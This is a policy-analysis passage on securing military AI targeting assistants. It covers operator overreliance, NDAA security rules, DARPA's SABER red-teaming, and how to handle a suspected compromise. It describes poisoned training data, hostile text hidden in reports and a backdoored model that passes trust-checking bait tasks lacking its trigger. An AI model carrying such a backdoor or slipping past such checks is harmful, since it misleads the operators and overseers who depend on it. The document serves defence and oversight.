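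Operators who have to write down their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice must examine the evidence themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accepted advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so busy staff might look for ways around them.

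This measure does not remove the problem, since participants in both aircraft experiments recorded an answer first and some still changed it to follow wrong advice. But the first answer gives the unit a record that the adversary did not influence through the advice. If operators repeatedly change correct judgements about the same type of target after seeing the assistant's advice, staff can see the pattern. The measure is harder to apply to a summary of forty reports, because the major would have to read them all before forming her own view. She could do this for a few summaries a day.

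Showing operators how certain the machine is may help them decide what to check. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI, but that judging this better did not by itself make their decisions more accurate. In an attack, the adversary may control the score as well as the advice. A unit should therefore compare scores with results. About 90% of the identifications marked 90% certain should be right.

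According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations of the output are not a dependable substitute for this checking, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Independent evidence and time to check

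A second reviewer helps most if that person sees different evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers each catch 20% of plausible errors. If their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 36%. They will probably do worse if both read the same misleading screen, so a second signature on the same AI summary may add little. If the second reviewer works from the original images and catches 60%, the pair will catch 68%.

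The reviewer with the original images should reach a conclusion before hearing what the assistant recommended. Otherwise the first officer may pass on the assistant's error in conversation, and the two conclusions will no longer be independent.

Checking also takes time. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter time limits and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. The Patriot case shows more clearly that a person with the formal power to refuse may have only a minute to use it.

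At the pace officials reported for Maven in Iran, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, a single team reviewing every target would have had less than three minutes for each. Many teams presumably shared the work, but a commander who wants faster strikes must provide more reviewers or accept less checking. A unit could set a minimum checking time for planned strikes and use a different procedure for incoming missiles, where waiting may be more dangerous than a false alarm.

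### Noticing manipulation and responding to it

Operators who have been successfully deceived do not complain, because they believe the advice. If operators start rejecting fewer recommendations, the assistant could have improved, or the operators could have stopped checking. The unit therefore has to compare some of the advice that operators accepted with the original evidence.

Random checks can miss rare errors, just as they can miss a few poisoned training examples. The unit can improve its chances of catching such errors by concentrating its checks on disputed cases and decisions with serious consequences, where an adversary would have most reason to interfere. It should also look for errors that favour one outcome, such as repeatedly overlooking launchers in the same valley.

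Another method is to mix tasks with known answers in with the real ones. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI agent and a human analyst. A command centre gave each member "bait tasks", such as an image it had already identified, and lowered its trust in any member that answered wrongly. When its trust in a member fell too far, the centre reinstalled the robot's software, retrained the AI or replaced the analyst.

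The simulated team performed much better under attack with these checks, but the paper reports mission success under heavy attack as about 80% in its abstract and 60% in its introduction. A model with a backdoor could also pass every bait task that lacked its trigger, and an honest analyst might fail one because of fatigue.

When an operator suspects manipulation, the unit should save what the screen showed, the reports it was based on and the software version. Staff can then stop using the assistant for the affected type of decision and work from the original reports. Suspending only that function limits the damage if the suspicion is wrong, or if the adversary wanted the unit to abandon a useful system. If the same error appears in other functions, the unit has reason to suspend the whole assistant.

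Someone who was not involved in the original decisions should also review recent recommendations of the same kind, starting with those for strikes that have not yet happened. Operators will report suspicions sooner if a false alarm does not count against them. The unit can resume normal use of the system once it knows the cause and its operators have caught an acceptable share of new, plausible errors without rejecting too much good advice.

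## Security rules, red-team exercises and response to a compromise

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it uses and buys. The orders are part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the rules for contractors as a first. Congress left most of the detail to the Pentagon, and it is unclear how much it has written.

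### What the 2026 act requires

Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA gave the Pentagon 180 days to issue a security policy for all its AI, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The Pentagon also had until 31 August 2026 to report to Congress on gaps in its security, including the risks from AI tools that staff use without permission.

Section 1513 covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards, then change its procurement rules so that these companies must follow it. The two sections list different threats, although neither list is exhaustive.

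| Subject | Section 1512, department policy | Section 1513, contractor framework |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk | Not named | Named |
| Data poisoning | Not named, but "supply chain attacks" could include it | Named |
| Tampering | Named | Named |
| Theft | Data leaks and copying a model through its answers | Theft or exposure of systems and data |
| Prompt injection | Named | Not named |
| Monitoring | Standards required | Continuous monitoring required |
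| Incident reporting | Not named | Procedures required |

Section 1513 protects technology including weights, source code, training data and the software that tests a model. The framework could therefore address a dishonest tester as well as a thief. But it binds only companies with their own Pentagon agreement, so a labelling firm that works for a model developer would have to follow the rules only if the developer passed them on.

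Congress wants the strictest protection for the most capable models, similar to that for national security systems. This approach addresses the theft of a frontier model better than the sabotage of a small one. A detector on a drone's own processor may be a simple program, but tampering with it could kill people. Section 1513 also calls for protection in proportion to the harm from theft or tampering, so the Pentagon could give the detector stricter protection. In 2024, the Army was already planning to sort systems by the harm that a compromise could cause. In *The Calculus of Caution*, Swanson (2024), a senior Army official for data and software, described three layers of protection, ranging from one for tools that could do little harm if compromised to one for models that "cannot be compromised".

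The Pentagon must also weigh how much its requirements slow AI development and deployment against how much they improve security. This is reasonable, because a late model can also lead to deaths. But officials can't count the attacks a rule prevented as they can count days of delay, so they may choose speed too often. Congress asked for a transparent comparison. If officials recorded the risk they had assumed as well as the delay, someone could check their judgement after an incident.

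Section 1515 gives the Pentagon until 18 December 2026 to add AI to the cybersecurity training that all its staff must take. The one-sentence text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) does not specify what the training must cover about AI. A few slides on data poisoning would probably meet the requirement, though operators may learn more from seeing an AI system fail.

### Deadlines and contractor checks

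The department policy and a progress update on section 1513 were both due on 16 June 2026. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself, as Crowell & Moring pointed out. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner commentary, later noted that the June date had passed. In August, another commentary, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the section 1512 report as still to come. It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered any of these documents on time. The update and the report go to congressional committees, and the act does not require the Pentagon to publish them, so the lack of public information is weak evidence either way.

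The Pentagon has meanwhile weakened the system it was supposed to build the contractor rules on. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect controlled unclassified information, which GenAI.mil also handles. From 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed an outside audit. The Pentagon suspended that phase in July, saying the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work (CNA, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). In September it ordered contracting officers to remove the audit requirement from existing contracts and open competitions.

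Contractors still have to meet the basic standards, assess themselves and report cyber incidents, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The government can also inspect some contractors itself.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the pause by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that a certificate describes only one moment. She is right about certificates, but a self-assessment also describes one moment and lacks an independent check. Dropping the outside audit would save small businesses only about a third of the cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives official estimates of $593,800 for a certification with the audit and $388,600 for one without.

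### Changes proposed for 2027

The next NDAA has not yet changed these rules. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that people familiar with the negotiations expected the final text within days. The House had passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version.

The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A subcommittee draft from May, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, describes how it would work. An incident could be a near miss or a serious drop in a system's performance, so a unit could report suspicious omissions without proving an attack. An official would decide whether each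 report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. The Pentagon could not retaliate against contractors or subcontractors who reported in good faith.

For a department-wide incident, the Pentagon would have to write a plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. The draft makes no exception for combat, so this rule could force the Pentagon to suspend a system during an operation. Officials could avoid a suspension by putting the incident in a lower category. The draft also calls for "prompt" reports but sets no deadline in hours.

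Another part of the draft would make Hegseth's 30-day target for new models a legal objective and pair it with adversarial tests, supply-chain checks and a registry of model versions. A further part would require updated policies for autonomous weapons and for decision-support systems used in targeting. The Senate committee's bill would standardise how the services manage security risk and set up a department-wide system for agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

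Congress has few ways to enforce such orders. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found that the Senate version of the bill often restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

NATO's approach is more general. In 2021 its members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This covers suspension, which sections 1512 and 1513 do not mention. But the principle sets no deadline, reporting procedure or contract term, and each country decides how to apply it. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) notes that the Pentagon's own earlier AI policies contain a similar principle. Units in both North America and Europe still need a written procedure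 specifying who may switch a system off.

### SABER and tests of language models

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to attack military AI under realistic conditions. It aims to build an exemplary red team with the tools to assess systems already in use. DARPA argues that researchers have tested poisoning, deceptive patches and model theft mostly in simulations or in physical settings far more orderly than a battlefield, and concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

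According to DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, is particularly concerned that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks. An enemy might, for example, camouflage a truck to fool a drone's detector and jam the radio link so that the crew cannot check the image. Without the jamming, the camouflage might fail because a person would see the truck.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, described a plan for four months of preparation, then nine months of work that includes four exercises. Teams would repeatedly test attacks on uncrewed ground vehicles and establish baseline measurements for both the attacking "red" teams and the defending "blue" teams. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million SABER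 contract. If the schedule started then, the nine months of work would end around March 2027.

DARPA does not appear to have published any findings or fixes from the exercises. SABER is therefore evidence that the Pentagon takes the threat seriously, but it does not yet show how well attacks work in the field.

SABER will also reveal little about assistants such as the targeting cell's. DARPA (2025) told a prospective bidder that the exercises would not include language models. The exercises focus on models that classify their inputs, such as a detector that labels vehicles.

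The Pentagon has published some results for language models, though not for targeting. In January 2025 its AI office announced the findings of a pilot in military medicine, which it ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The office planned to turn the results into test data for judging future products, but it did not announce specific fixes. The count of weaknesses and biases is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and it may include many ordinary errors that occur without an attacker.

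Section 1507 of the 2026 act forbids the Secretary to eliminate certain cyber red teams without first certifying the decision to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A protected team could still have too few staff to test a new model every month.

### What a red team's result proves

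A successful attack proves that a weakness exists under particular conditions. If testers record those conditions, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend, the unit can judge whether an enemy could carry out the same attack and can repeat it after a fix. Testers should also run each attack several times, because a model may respond differently to the same input.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a short test can miss a rare weakness. If an attack works 2% of the time, a red team that makes 30 independent attempts has about a 55% chance of seeing them all fail.

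The result also covers only the methods the team tried. A red team may have two weeks and orders not to damage anything, whereas a state may have years and no such orders. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends competitions like Gray Swan's to keep security tests up to date with attackers' methods.

After a fix, testers need to try both the original attack and new attacks with the same goal, since a model trained to resist known attacks may still fail against reworded ones.

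### Responding to a suspected compromise

Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 specifies what a unit should do when it suspects that a deployed model has been compromised. The order of the steps matters, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence and a slow warning can let bad output spread. Suppose an analyst in the targeting cell notices at noon that three of the morning's summaries omitted launchers that drone crews had reported.

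The major has to decide at once whether staff may keep acting on the summaries. She doesn't need proof of an attack, since the omissions are dangerous whatever caused them. She can stop using the assistant for targeting and hold any planned strike that depends on a summary until someone has read the original reports.

Staff then need another way to do the work. If forty reports arrive every hour and each takes six minutes to read and note down, four people could just keep up. A cell that has used AI to shrink to 20 people may not have four to spare at night, so it might read only the reports about planned strikes. A backup assistant would be faster, but it must not run on the suspect model or read the same reports unchecked.

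Before anyone restarts or reinstalls the assistant, an administrator should copy everything investigators would need to repeat the error. This includes the model file, its standing instructions and settings, the reports in the order the assistant received them, the summaries and the log of its actions. If the model runs on a company's online service, the unit can't copy the weights, so it has to ask the company to keep that version. It should ask the same day, because a monthly update could replace the only copy. The House draft would require a way for investigators to get logs and model information quickly.

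Finding the affected decisions can take a lot of work. An assistant that writes a summary every hour produces 720 in 30 days. Rechecking them at 20 minutes each would take 240 hours, or 15 days for two people working eight-hour shifts. Investigators should therefore begin with decisions that commanders can still change. They also have to follow the output beyond the cell, since other AI tools may have read the shared map and other headquarters may run the same model version. A registry of model versions would help them find those headquarters.

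The unit can restore an earlier version of the model once it has a reason to trust that version. A valid signature is not enough, as the October release of LiteLLM showed, and a version that predates the first known error may already contain the backdoor. Restoring the model will also not help if hostile text in a report caused the problem, because the clean copy would process the same report.

Before the assistant is used again, testers should repeat the conditions that produced the omissions. The number of repeats needed depends on how often the error occurred. If the suspect version omitted a launcher in 30% of reruns, 20 clean reruns are strong evidence that something has changed. If it omitted one in only 5%, an unrepaired model would pass 20 reruns about 36% of the time, and testers would need about 60 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. Apollo Research recommends that officials set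 acceptable failure rates in their test plans beforehand. Otherwise, a commander who wants the assistant back could decide that the latest result is good enough.

Allies and suppliers should be told about the problem long before this work is finished, because they may be relying on the same model. An early warning can give the model version, the symptom and the time without claiming an attack. The supplier can then look for the fault elsewhere and prepare a clean copy. However, if one of the supplier's employees planted the fault, a wide announcement would give that person a chance to delete evidence, so the unit should first contact a few trusted people at the company. US rules already require contractors to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon, but a unit that wants to warn suppliers or allies has to arrange that in advance.

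### Suspending a system during operations

In combat the major may only suspect a compromise, and suspending the assistant does some harm even if she is right. If an hour with a compromised assistant does ten times as much harm as an hour without any assistant, and a sound assistant does no harm, she should suspend it whenever the chance of compromise is above 10%. Nobody in a headquarters could calculate these numbers precisely, but the comparison shows why waiting for certainty would be a mistake.

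It also shows how an enemy could exploit her caution. The enemy doesn't have to compromise the assistant if it can make a 10% chance of compromise seem plausible, for example by planting a document in which it claims to have access to the model. If each hoax led to a six-hour suspension, four hoaxes a day would keep the assistant out of use. A unit that learned to ignore such warnings would be more vulnerable to a real attack.

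One way out is to give more weight to clues that are hard to fake. Anyone can write a boastful document, but an unexplained change to the model file is much harder to produce without access. Repeated omissions that analysts have confirmed against the original reports are a reason to stop relying on the assistant even if no enemy is involved. The major could respond to the document with extra checks and suspend the assistant only for the file change or the confirmed omissions.

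If staff also practise working without the assistant every month, suspending it for six hours does less damage, and the enemy gains less from a hoax. During a suspension, the assistant can keep running in isolation while nobody acts on its output. This gives investigators more examples of the fault and may hide the suspension from an enemy watching for a change. The unit can also set the suspension to lapse after, say, four hours unless a named officer renews it, so that somebody has to look at the evidence again.

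These measures suit planned strikes. A crew defending against incoming missiles may have a minute to decide, as the Patriot crews did, and cannot investigate in that time. Its commanders must decide in advance which signs of tampering will switch the system to a simpler mode and who may order the change. The Army's three layers could help them decide, because a model that would do little harm if compromised does not need the same rule as one that identifies missiles.

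### Telling an error from an attack afterwards

A launcher can be missing from a strike list because of ordinary model error, poisoned training data, hostile text or an operator's mistake. Investigators can identify the cause only by repeating the work and changing one factor at a time.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Why doubt may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model error | A trusted model makes similar omissions | The trusted model may share the same hidden flaw |
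| Poisoned training data | Omissions follow one odd feature and stop in a copy trained without the suspect data | A model can also learn a strange association by accident |
| Hostile text | The launcher reappears when investigators remove one report | Harmless but confusing text can have the same effect |
| Operator's mistake | The saved summary included the launcher | Without a record of the screen, nobody can confirm what she saw |

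A pattern of errors can suggest a systematic cause, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended it. If an assistant normally omits 1% of reported launchers at random, the chance that it omits three of ten in one valley is about one in 9,000. Even across 500 valleys, there would be only about a 6% chance of seeing such a cluster anywhere. Investigators could reasonably conclude that the cause is systematic, but an enemy might have planted a trigger in that valley, or one drone crew there might describe launchers with an unusual abbreviation that the assistant doesn't recognise.

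Operators' memories are a poor substitute for records. The *Vincennes* investigators could check the crew's reports against the Aegis recordings, but a unit that saves only the final strike list could not make that comparison. If the unit deleted the old model after an update, it also could not rerun the model to reproduce the error.

Some cases will therefore remain unsolved. An investigator under pressure to name a cause may blame the major, because her decision is the best-documented step, or an enemy, because that excuses everyone else. Recording the cause as unknown is more honest, and it need not delay a remedy, since analysts can read every report from the valley themselves until someone finds the cause.
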